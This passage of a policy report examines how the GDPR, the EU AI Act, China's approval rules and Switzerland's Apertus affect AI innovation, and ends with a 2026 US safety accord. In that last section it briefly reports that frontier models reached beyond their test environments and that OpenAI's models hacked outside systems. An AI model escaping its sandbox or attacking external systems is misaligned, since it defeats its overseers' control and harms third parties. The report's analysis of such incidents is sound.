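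*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, EU firms stored 26 percent less data than comparable American firms and used 15 percent less computing. The researchers calculate that the law made data 22 percent more expensive. But data is a small part of what most firms spend, so total production costs rose by only 0.1 percent in manufacturing and 0.6 percent in software. Across the industries studied, the increase still totals €18.1 billion a year.

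Martin and von Grafenstein (2026), in *Innovation and the GDPR*, reject this estimate. European demand for cloud services quadrupled between 2018 and 2022, but American demand apparently grew even faster. American investment in AI took off in 2018, which could explain much of the gap. They also find it odd that manufacturers reduced their storage most, by 40 percent, when software companies generally handle more personal data. And the GDPR regulates computing on personal data as well as storing it, so a shift between the two is a poor measure of the law's cost. These objections are strong enough that the 26 percent shouldn't count as a measured effect of the law.

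The effect on profits was more modest. *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) compared firms that depended more on European customers with firms that depended less on them. Technology firms' profits fell by 2.1 percent because their costs rose, while their sales did not fall.

### Small losses and some gains

The burden fell most heavily on small firms, which have fewer sales to spread legal fees over. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the most robust finding in research on the GDPR and argues that the heaviest duties should apply only to the largest companies. UCLA Anderson Review reports that drug-development partnerships declined slightly at large firms and significantly at small ones.

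Some firms benefited from the GDPR. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a study of 11 large American financial companies, in which those with more European business later invested more in AI and had more profitable AI innovations. The GDPR had forced them to put their data in order, which they needed to do for AI anyway. However, we can infer little about an ordinary European manufacturer from 11 rich companies that could also take advantage of looser American rules. Websites' use of tracking and similar tools fell by about 15 percent after the GDPR took effect in May 2018 but had largely recovered by the end of the year, partly because regulators tolerated consent pop-ups that steer people towards agreeing.

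German firms' total innovation output had not fallen by 2020, but its composition had changed. Sales from products new only to the firm rose by 1.8 percent, and sales from products new to the market fell by 0.9 percent. Many of the products new only to the firm may just have been old ones altered to comply with the law.

Martin and von Grafenstein think that the GDPR significantly harms innovation, although they had expected so little effect that their working title was "Much Ado about Little?". Most of the effects that economists have measured are small, though, and the data generally end around 2021. Their conclusion relies heavily on surveys by Bitkom, a German association of digital companies. Each year since 2020, between 56 and 100 percent of its respondents have said that the GDPR made an innovation project fail or stopped them from trying one. When the research institute ZEW surveyed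 German firms in 2019, only 35 percent said that the law had complicated innovation. An industry association has a reason to publicise complaints, but Bitkom's own figure for 2019 was 14 percent, so the burden may really have grown.

The most important result for the third path is that the GDPR did not increase trust, according to the only empirical study of the question that Martin and von Grafenstein found. In interviews, people say they like having their data stored in Europe, but there is little evidence that this leads them to adopt new technology. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, found that economists had mostly, though not always, documented harm to firms, along with some real improvements in privacy. The benefits are harder to measure, so a list of measured effects will tend to make the law look worse than it is.

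### A French threshold and the Porter hypothesis

French labour law offers a particularly clean natural experiment because many of its duties, such as setting up a works council and a health and safety committee, start when a firm has 50 employees. A company with 49 employees is otherwise much like one with 51, so a sudden change at that size is probably due to the rules.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* that firms just below the threshold were unusually unlikely to innovate. When demand grew in their export markets, these firms also responded with less innovation than others did. They apparently preferred to stay small. The economists estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent.

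Only minor innovations declined. A firm that was going to cross the threshold had good reason to attempt an innovation big enough to offset the extra costs. The German results on the GDPR show the opposite pattern, with slightly fewer major innovations and more minor ones. The difference makes sense because a privacy law is hardest to apply to new uses of data, whereas a works council costs the same whatever the firm invents.

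The AI Act also imposes extra duties above a threshold. If training a general-purpose model took more than $10^{25}$ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". A leading American company is unlikely to limit its models to avoid those duties, because staying at the frontier is worth too much, but a smaller developer might if its next model would only just pass the threshold.

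Strict rules could also make firms more competitive. The economist Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that well-designed environmental laws push companies to find better ways of working, and that the savings can exceed the cost of compliance. The weak form of the Porter hypothesis is that regulation stimulates innovation, and the strong form is that it makes firms more profitable.

Research supports the weak form of the Porter hypothesis better than the strong form. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, combined 58 papers and found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation. This isn't very surprising, since rules against pollution create demand for equipment that reduces it. Evidence on the strong form is mixed. *Empirical Evidence on the Effects of Environmental Policy Stringency on Productivity Growth* found that after rules tightened,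 productivity growth rose only at the most technologically advanced firms and slowed at the least productive third. Deixelberger (2026), in *Environmental policies and firm productivity*, calls the overall evidence inconclusive after decades of research.

The GDPR had a Porter effect, but much of the benefit went abroad. Companies needed software to track consent and control access to data, and several start-ups that sold it became worth over a billion dollars. Most of the leading start-ups are American, according to Martin and von Grafenstein. European founders had less venture capital and a smaller market for such software, split among many countries. If the AI Act creates demand for safety testing and auditing, European firms could lose that market in the same way.

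### Strict rules and unclear rules

A firm can plan for a strict rule if it knows what the rule requires. Suppose a product would earn €3 million and a clear rule makes its developer spend €1 million on tests. The developer still makes €2 million, so it launches. Now suppose the law is vague, and the product has a 70 percent chance of being legal as it stands and a 30 percent chance of drawing a €12 million fine. The expected fine is €3.6 million, more than the product would earn, so the developer drops it even though it is probably legal.

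About 80 percent of German companies call legal uncertainty under the GDPR a major challenge, and a similar share had not fully implemented the law six years after it took effect. In Bitkom's 2024 survey, 52 percent said the law obstructed their use of AI. Yet 44 percent of those firms also said it gave them legal certainty, so a law can be clear in some areas but not others.

Martin and von Grafenstein disagree about what to do. Martin would relax the restrictions on using data. Von Grafenstein thinks the law already allows much of what people believe it forbids, and would concentrate on making it clearer and easier to apply. Their review doesn't settle the question, because researchers haven't systematically tested which part of the law causes the harm. Medical research gives von Grafenstein's view some support. Researchers at a German university hospital shared very little clinical data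 despite wanting to, and thought Dutch and Austrian authorities applied the same law more helpfully.

The GDPR example also weakens the argument that one EU rulebook is simpler than dozens of American state laws. TechCentral.ie's *European data economy continues upward trend despite GDPR concerns* (2026) reports that member states still interpret the GDPR differently, and that smaller firms struggle with this most. Differences between American state laws may also burden companies less than the number of laws suggests. If one state requires an incident report within three days and another within fifteen, a company can send both within three. Problems arise only when the laws conflict or each state requires different paperwork. For frontier developers, the AI Act should be more uniform than the GDPR because the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models centrally, but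 national authorities will still supervise most of the sensitive uses.

### AI products that reached Europe late

Several well-known AI products arrived in the EU months after their first release. The table lists the public launch dates and the reasons companies or regulators gave for the delays.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Wait | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information |
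| Claude's website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | None given |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, text only | 18 months | Complex European rules, including a privacy dispute over training on users' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | The EU's competition law for digital platforms |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months | No single law named |
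| Meta's Llama 3.2 image-reading models | September 2024 | Withheld at launch | – | "Unpredictable" regulation |

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so they can't have directly caused these delays. When companies gave a reason, it was usually privacy or competition law. Apple's case is a small natural experiment, because its competition-law obligations covered the iPhone but not the Mac. Mac owners in the EU could use Apple Intelligence in American English from October 2024, so the law, or Apple's response to it, held back the iPhone version. But Apple didn't release the German and French versions anywhere until spring 2025, so many Europeans would have waited for their own language anyway.

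Britain kept a privacy law almost identical to the GDPR after leaving the EU, yet Bard and Claude's website were available there from the first day. The wording of the GDPR alone doesn't explain why EU users had to wait. Regulators may have enforced the law differently, or companies may have found one national regulator easier to deal with. Sora came late to Britain too, which suggests that EU rules were not the only cause of its delay in the EU.

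These cases can't show how common delays are, because on-time launches rarely make the news and companies that dislike a law have an incentive to blame it. A fair count would record when every major AI release over several years reached each country. It would also have to separate delays caused by law from those caused by translation or shortages of computing power.

### The AI Act's costs and how far the GDPR is a guide

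The first estimates of the AI Act's costs date from 2021, when the law was only a proposal. In its impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost a developer €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs equal 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. The Commission, which had proposed the law, also paid for the underlying study.

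The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent foundation takes money from technology companies, used figures from the same study to predict a total cost of €31 billion over five years. It calculated that a small business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for a single high-risk system, mainly because it would have to set up a formal quality management system. That would be 40 percent of its profit if it earned a 10 percent margin. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study objected that many firms already did much of what the law would require, so the centre had counted costs those firms would have had anyway. Both figures are forecasts, not measurements of what firms have paid.

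The GDPR burdened small firms more heavily than large ones, and this pattern will probably hold among companies that build products for sensitive uses, such as hiring or medicine. It applies much less to the largest frontier developers. A hypothetical compliance bill of €20 million would take half the revenue of a start-up with sales of €40 million, but Anthropic earned more than that every three hours in the third quarter of 2026. For Anthropic, the time spent on tests would matter much more than their price, and the GDPR studies don't measure the effect of reaching the frontier a few months late.

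Another difference is that the GDPR restricts personal data, which many firms use, while the AI Act mostly requires the developers of the largest models to document, test and secure them. Unclear duties under either law could deter investors. Still, the GDPR can't explain most of Europe's weakness in frontier AI. In a separate study, Frey and Presidente found that AI patenting by EU companies fell by only 1.1 percent after 2018. Jia and her colleagues found that the GDPR reduced the number of deals by 26 percent. Even if it had cut the value of AI venture investment by as much, Europe's total for 2023 would have been about $11 billion without the law, rather than $8 billion, compared with $68 billion in the United States.

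### The price of moving first

Technopolis Group expects that companies that rush will face suspensions and lawsuits later. ChatGPT's suspension in Italy is an early test of that prediction. At the end of March 2023, four months after the launch, Italy's privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access from the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

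Users seem to have suffered at least as much as OpenAI. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered as more people used tools that bypass such blocks. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company said was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period. OpenAI appealed. At its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, it would take in that amount in less than four hours. Waiting until every European privacy question was settled would have cost it far more than the fine.

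Anthropic's legal trouble was much more expensive. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books. A judge had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The Rio Times reports that the settlement won final approval in July 2026. It was larger than Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2025, but a year later it equalled about eight days of revenue. Claude stayed on sale throughout, so the case did not make its deployment "stop-start".

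Anthropic could have lawfully bought printed books and scanned them, as it later did. At a hypothetical $20 a copy, half a million books would have cost $10 million, plus scanning. Buying them from the start would have been better financially if it had delayed Claude by a few weeks. If it had delayed Claude by a year, Anthropic might have lost more than the $1.5 billion settlement, since its quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in the year after the settlement.

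## National cases: the European Union, China and Switzerland

Comparing countries measures a rule's burden less precisely than comparing firms on either side of a legal threshold, because countries also differ in capital, chips, electricity and customers. It can still show whether strict rules keep a country away from the frontier and whether lighter ones are enough to get it there. The EU has a detailed law and little computing power. China has strict controls and rather more computing power than the EU. Switzerland has funded a small model of its own, built with care to comply with the law.

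### What the EU demands of a frontier developer

The AI Act has separate rules for makers of general-purpose models and for companies that use AI for sensitive purposes. Since August 2025, anyone putting a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to document it, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The law firm Cooley points out that the Act covers companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market.

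Developers of models above the Act's "systemic risk" threshold of $10^{25}$ training operations have heavier duties. They must notify the European Commission, test the model (partly by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

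The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security only to those with systemic risk. A developer that signs the safety chapter decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It tests its models for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It then sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. It must report the most urgent incidents, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within two days.

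Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Under the Act and the code, a developer submits its report and launches without waiting for permission. A company that already tests its models thoroughly, as most of the large signatories say they do, might therefore lose little time. The Act gives public bodies real control, but mostly after release, when the Commission can order changes or take the model off the market.

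The heavier duties probably now apply to Mistral too. According to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, the company trained Large 4 on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips for about two months. Such a chip can perform roughly $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second. If the chips averaged a fifth of that speed, the total for two months, or 5.2 million seconds, is

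$$4{,}000 \times (2.5 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.2 \times (5.2 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.0 \times 10^{25}.$$

At a third of full speed it would be $1.7 \times 10^{25}$. If this rough estimate is right, Europe's leading developer did not keep its model small to avoid the rules, unlike the French firms that stayed below 50 employees to avoid regulation.

### The postponed duties and legal certainty

In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and dozens of other European executives asked the EU to pause the Act for two years. They got part of what they wanted a year later, when the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July and is the first substantive amendment to the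 Act, according to the legal news publication National Law Review.

| Duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties, such as disclosing that a chatbot is a machine | 2 August 2026 | Largely unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit decisions | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
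| High-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes child abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official explanation for the change. The technical standards for compliance were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise companies, which made compliance a heavier burden than lawmakers expected. In a statement reproduced in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, member states' governments defended the change as "providing greater legal certainty".

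That defence has some merit. Enforcing a rule before anyone has explained how to meet it creates uncertainty that can make a firm abandon a legal product. The Omnibus also clears up some doubts about the Act's scope. For example, a component that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient doesn't count as a safety component. The AI Office will supervise most products built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group makes both the model and the product, which should reduce disagreements between national authorities.

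But the EU published the new dates on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline, or "at the very last minute", as the law firm Garrigues puts it in *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. A company that had spent €1 million preparing for August 2026 would have spent it 16 months early, at a cost of about €100,000 if its capital costs 8 percent a year. It may also have to redo some of the work once the standards arrive. A competitor that gambled on a delay would have avoided both costs, so companies now have a reason to gamble on another delay before December 2027.

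The postponement therefore weakens the claim to legal certainty mainly for sensitive uses, because frontier developers got the timetable they had been promised. Technopolis Group's prediction of faster adoption depends heavily on the postponed rules, so nobody can properly test it before 2028.

### Europe's results

Europe is far behind in producing frontier models. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and 3 from Europe. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in its sample and China 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for Europe and everyone else. The sample covers a minority of the world's AI computers, so these shares are approximate.

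| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3 |
| AI venture capital, 2023 | $68 billion | $15 billion | $8 billion (EU) |
| Share of sampled AI computing power, 2025 | 75% | 15% | Under 10% |

China attracted less than twice as much AI venture capital as the EU but produced five times as many notable models. This is partly because venture capital excludes spending by the Chinese state and by large companies such as Alibaba.

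Mistral is Europe's main attempt to catch up. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at €21 billion in September 2026, up from €11.7 billion a year earlier. Its revenue is much smaller than its American rivals'. In February 2026 the Financial Times put Mistral's annualised revenue at over $400 million, about twenty times as much as a year before, but Anthropic took in that much every two or three days in the third quarter.

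*Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that Mistral's Large 4 scored 26 on Artificial Analysis' general index, placing it tenth of the 23 models compared. It does better at coding, and Mistral calls it the best open-weight coding model, but its lead is very small. Large 4 scored 19.7 percent on one coding test, compared with 19.3 percent for China's DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and 41 percent on another, compared with 40 percent for GLM-5.3, also Chinese. Mistral compared it with Kimi K3 but not with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka ranked as the best open-weight model in December.

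Mistral practised a mild form of governed deployment. It offered a preview on 6 October but held back the weights for about three weeks while developers, security specialists and governments tested the model. The delay seems to have harmed the company little, because customers could already use the preview and Mistral kept improving the model. The model's score on the second coding test rose from 28 to 41 percent during the wait.

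Mistral also reports that the finished model refused 96.6 percent of malicious requests for help with hacking, the highest rate it measured among open models. But Maier points out that anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing. If a serious danger were discovered after release, neither Mistral nor the AI Office could recall the downloaded copies, so the three weeks of testing mattered more than they would for a closed model.

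Mistral's growth is better evidence of demand for independence than of demand for safety. Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's ML4 as it bets on EU sovereignty* (2026) describes Mistral's bet that European "sovereignty" will win customers. A company can run Large 4 on its own computers, keep its data there and keep using the model if a foreign government objects. These features give the buyer control, but a model could offer them without being any safer for other people.

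### Rules, money, energy and a divided market

In *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a report for the European Commission, former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi blamed regulation for part of Europe's weakness. The EU had around 100 laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and the complexity favoured large companies that could afford to deal with it. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

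His report also gives evidence for other causes. The EU accounted for 5 percent of the venture capital raised worldwide, compared with 52 percent for the United States and 40 percent for China. Between 2008 and 2021, Europeans founded 147 start-ups that came to be worth over $1 billion, and 40 of them moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones.

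Electricity prices matter less for training a model than this ratio suggests. If each of Mistral's 4,000 chips used 2 kilowatts, including cooling, two months of training would take about 11,500 megawatt-hours. That would cost €1.7 million at a hypothetical European price of €150 per megawatt-hour and €0.7 million at an American price of €60. The chips would cost €160 million at €40,000 each. A data centre that used a gigawatt all year would pay about €800 million more at the European price. That is a serious disadvantage, but it is small compared with the tens of billions needed to build and equip such a data centre.

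Market fragmentation is harder to measure. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that barriers between EU countries were equivalent to tariffs of about 44 percent on goods and 110 percent on services. It inferred this from how little the countries trade with each other, so the figures include the effects of language and taste as well as law. A developer can sell access to a model across a border much more easily than a start-up can sell software to hospitals with different languages, insurers and purchasing rules. Fragmentation therefore probably does more harm to companies that apply AI than to those that build general models.

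Capital is the most convincing explanation for the EU's lag at the frontier. Anthropic's spending commitments alone are more than a hundred times what the EU's AI companies raised in venture capital in 2023. The timing is also evidence against blaming the AI Act, since the United States already had most of the leading models and computers before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began.

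Light rules are evidently not enough to produce a frontier developer. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and Japan's 2025 AI law includes no fines for developers. Yet Downing found in October 2026 that Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China, so no independent British or Japanese developer had a better one. Google DeepMind is based in London, but it has belonged to an American company since 2014.

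Regulation could still have widened the funding gap by deterring investors, as the GDPR seems to have done. But that effect was far too small to explain the gap, and repealing the AI Act would not close it.

The policy consultancy DeHavilland reaches a similar view in *Tech Sovereignty Package, part 2* (Bottin, Nguyen and colleagues), which compares the three powers. It considers the EU strongest on trust and rules but weaker on capital and speed of deployment, and says that trust will attract buyers only if European products are competitively priced and available at scale. It also mentions one possible benefit of legitimacy. Americans increasingly oppose new data centres, while acceptance is much higher in the EU. If that lasts, Europe might get some of these data centres built with less resistance, though companies would still need enough money to buy the chips.

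### The dispute over building frontier models

In autumn 2026 Europe's leaders argued openly about whether to keep competing in frontier AI. On 15 October Mensch published an essay called "Build or surrender", in which he called leaving frontier models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake". According to Constantin, he argued that Europe already pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year, and that the owner of a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and how long each version stays available. A few days later Mensch warned that Europe would get only "leftovers".

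Jarek Kutylowski, chief executive of the German translation company DeepL, agrees. He points out that some of the money businesses used to spend on software engineers now goes to AI models. If the models are American, he argues, that money leaves Europe.

According to Constantin, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen took the opposite view in her State of the Union address, arguing that Europe has more to gain from using frontier AI than from building it. The head of Legora, a Swedish company that sells AI to lawyers, agrees with her. Each executive's position fits his business, since Mistral sells models and Legora builds on them. In September, von der Leyen also called for pacing frontier models, according to the headline of Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Europe would give up little by pacing because it has few frontier models to slow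 down.

Mensch's point about the trade balance is weaker than his point about control. If a European law firm saves €100 of work by paying €20 for an American model, the €20 leaves Europe but the firm is €80 better off. The danger is that a supplier without competitors could raise its price to €90, or that a government could cut off access. Competing suppliers, or an open-weight model almost as good, would limit the price increase, but they would help less if a task needed the very best model.

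Europe could therefore do well as a user as long as the followers stay close to the leaders and someone keeps publishing strong open models. Most of those models are now Chinese. If China stopped publishing them, or the gap between leaders and followers widened, the case for a European developer would become much stronger. Even Large 4, which few customers would choose over the best American models today, would then be valuable as insurance.

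The plans that followed try to do both. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a blueprint on 30 November, about four months early because AI was advancing fast. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) lists six priority sectors: health, transport, food and farming, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. Snabe expects Europe's industrial knowledge, good data and attention to safety to help it lead in these sectors. He recommends simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and more finance.

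Certification is the part closest to the third path, since it could let buyers see which products are safe. But Snabe wants it to be faster, and believes Europe has only 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). His blueprint, which is not binding, also calls for Europe to have 15 percent of the world's computing capacity by 2030. If Europe has 5 percent now and world capacity grows tenfold by then, Europe would need thirty times its current capacity.

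On 3 December the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens had pledged to work together on AI. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, Mistral and ASML will develop computing capacity for cutting-edge models, while other members will set up chip design centres and build models for car design and safety simulations. In a forecast for its own initiative, the French presidency estimates that the projects could add up to €150 billion a year to the EU economy by 2030–2035, or a little under 1 percent of its present size.

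Von der Leyen attended the event and said that Europe should invest where its dependence was riskiest, because both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology. Her position is closer to Mensch's than their argument in October suggested. Macron said that Europe could win the race and wanted to. The EU still has its safety law, but its leaders increasingly describe their goal as speed and independence. This is closer to Csernatoni's combination of rules and industrial policy than to Technopolis Group's "third course".

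### China's approval rules

Unlike the EU, China requires official clearance before a public launch, which complicates the contrast between European control and Chinese speed. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose public generative AI service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register the service. The company applies to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which forwards the application to headquarters.

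A 2024 technical standard sets out what the company has to test. The company compiles at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, which has to answer 90 percent acceptably. The model also has to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones. The company checks samples of its training data too.

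The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. It registered four or five a week in 2024, so the procedure hasn't kept new products off the market, but it can delay them. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August. Part of the wait was because the government was still writing the rules. Applications that use an already registered model can now follow a simpler procedure.

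Despite these controls, Chinese developers are close behind the Americans. Raschka puts the gap at 93 days and Mallaby at eight months, and on either figure China is well ahead of Europe. A country can therefore control releases strictly and still be near the frontier, at least if it has China's engineers, money and industrial base. DeHavilland credits China with a "highly certain regulatory environment", because the state aligns permits, funding and infrastructure with its industrial plans.

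This doesn't make China an example of the third path. Many of the 31 risks concern political content, and the first group covers threats to state power and the socialist system. A model could pass and still be able to help with a cyberattack. The regulator also answers to the government and the Communist Party, and no independent court can overrule it as courts can overrule the European Commission. China's experience shows that inspecting products before release need not ruin an industry, but not how equally strict tests for catastrophic dangers would affect one.

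The rules probably don't explain China's remaining lag either. They don't apply to models a company develops without offering to the public, so a laboratory can train its next model while the current one waits for approval. Chip shortages, however, do slow research. The United States banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the ban a year later. In December 2025, though, President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

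The controls have had a smaller effect than one might expect from the difference in computing power. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first ban, and the model came close to the best American ones of the time. The shortage gave Chinese engineers a strong reason to use chips efficiently. Access to good chips is evidently not enough on its own, since Mistral could legally buy better chips than DeepSeek and used about twice as many for Large 4, yet its model still trails several Chinese ones.

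Chinese laboratories may also stay close to the leaders partly by training on the outputs of the leaders' models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for this purpose. If such training accounts for much of their progress, China's position is better evidence of how easily a follower can keep up than of whether a country with strict release rules could lead.

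### Switzerland's Apertus

Switzerland has tried public development instead of a race between companies. In September 2025, two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training methods and the means to reconstruct the training data, whereas most developers of "open" models publish only the weights. They designed Apertus to comply with Swiss data protection and copyright law and with the EU's transparency rules.

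The developers removed pages from the training data if the website had asked AI companies not to collect them, even when the pages had been copied before the owners objected. According to *Apertus* (2025), the developers' technical report, this removed about 8 percent of their English text. They also filtered out some personal information and changed the training method to make the model less likely to memorise passages word for word.

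The loss of data seems to have done little harm. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan and colleagues, several of whom worked on Apertus, trained small models with and without the pages whose owners had opted out. Leaving out those pages barely affected general knowledge, but performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine fell when major publishers were missing. A lawful model can therefore be nearly as good as an unrestricted one for everyday questions but worse for a hospital, one of the places where advocates of the third path expect trust to matter most.

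Apertus was also fairly cheap to train. The developers estimate that the larger model would take about 90 days on 4,096 Nvidia chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. At a hypothetical rent of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $18 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. Training the larger model took roughly $6.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

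Apertus was far less capable than frontier models. In its developers' tests of general language understanding, the larger version averaged 67.5 percent, about the same as the 67.3 percent for Llama 3.1, an open model of the same size that Meta had released more than a year earlier, in July 2024. Apertus was weaker at mathematics and coding. It did cover over 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, which commercial developers have little reason to serve well.

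The missing pages mattered so little that obeying the law can't explain most of that gap. The developers had a small budget and put less work than commercial laboratories into the later stages of training that teach a model to reason and write code. Large 4 is some evidence of what a company can do with a similar number of chips, one generation newer, when it concentrates on those stages.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a cautious public project can make private developers more careful, but Apertus was never close enough to winning the race to have that effect. Its influence would have to come from customers. Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Swiss state, offered Apertus to businesses from the day of its release, but that doesn't show that it is popular. A better test would be how many Swiss banks, hospitals and public offices use it for regular work when they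 could also buy Claude or Gemini. These organisations can inspect Apertus's training data, which they can't do with a commercial model, but they have to decide whether that is worth weaker answers.

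## Early record of rules meant to bind every competitor

A developer gives up much less by being cautious if its competitors have to be cautious too. Companies, US states and the US and Chinese governments worked on shared rules in 2026, though few of those rules would make anyone slow down.

### The White House accord

In early June, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he had revoked an order by President Biden that placed requirements on developers.

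By September, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls and audits. A company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. An independent board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the problems get fixed.

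The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But the accord creates no legal duties or penalties and sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign, so it doesn't cover every competitor. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

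The board committee may be the most useful part. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that hears directly from the safety team would make such warnings harder to ignore. OpenAI was hardly slowing down, since it also presented products that day meant to make AI more independent.

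### The accord in Gan's model

Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. But the audits might lower the danger by making labs work harder on safety. The table gives Gan's results when every lab has to spend more of its computing power on safety.

| Every lab's safety share | Capability research by racing labs | Chance of catastrophe while racing | Chance of catastrophe with a common rule on speed |
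|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

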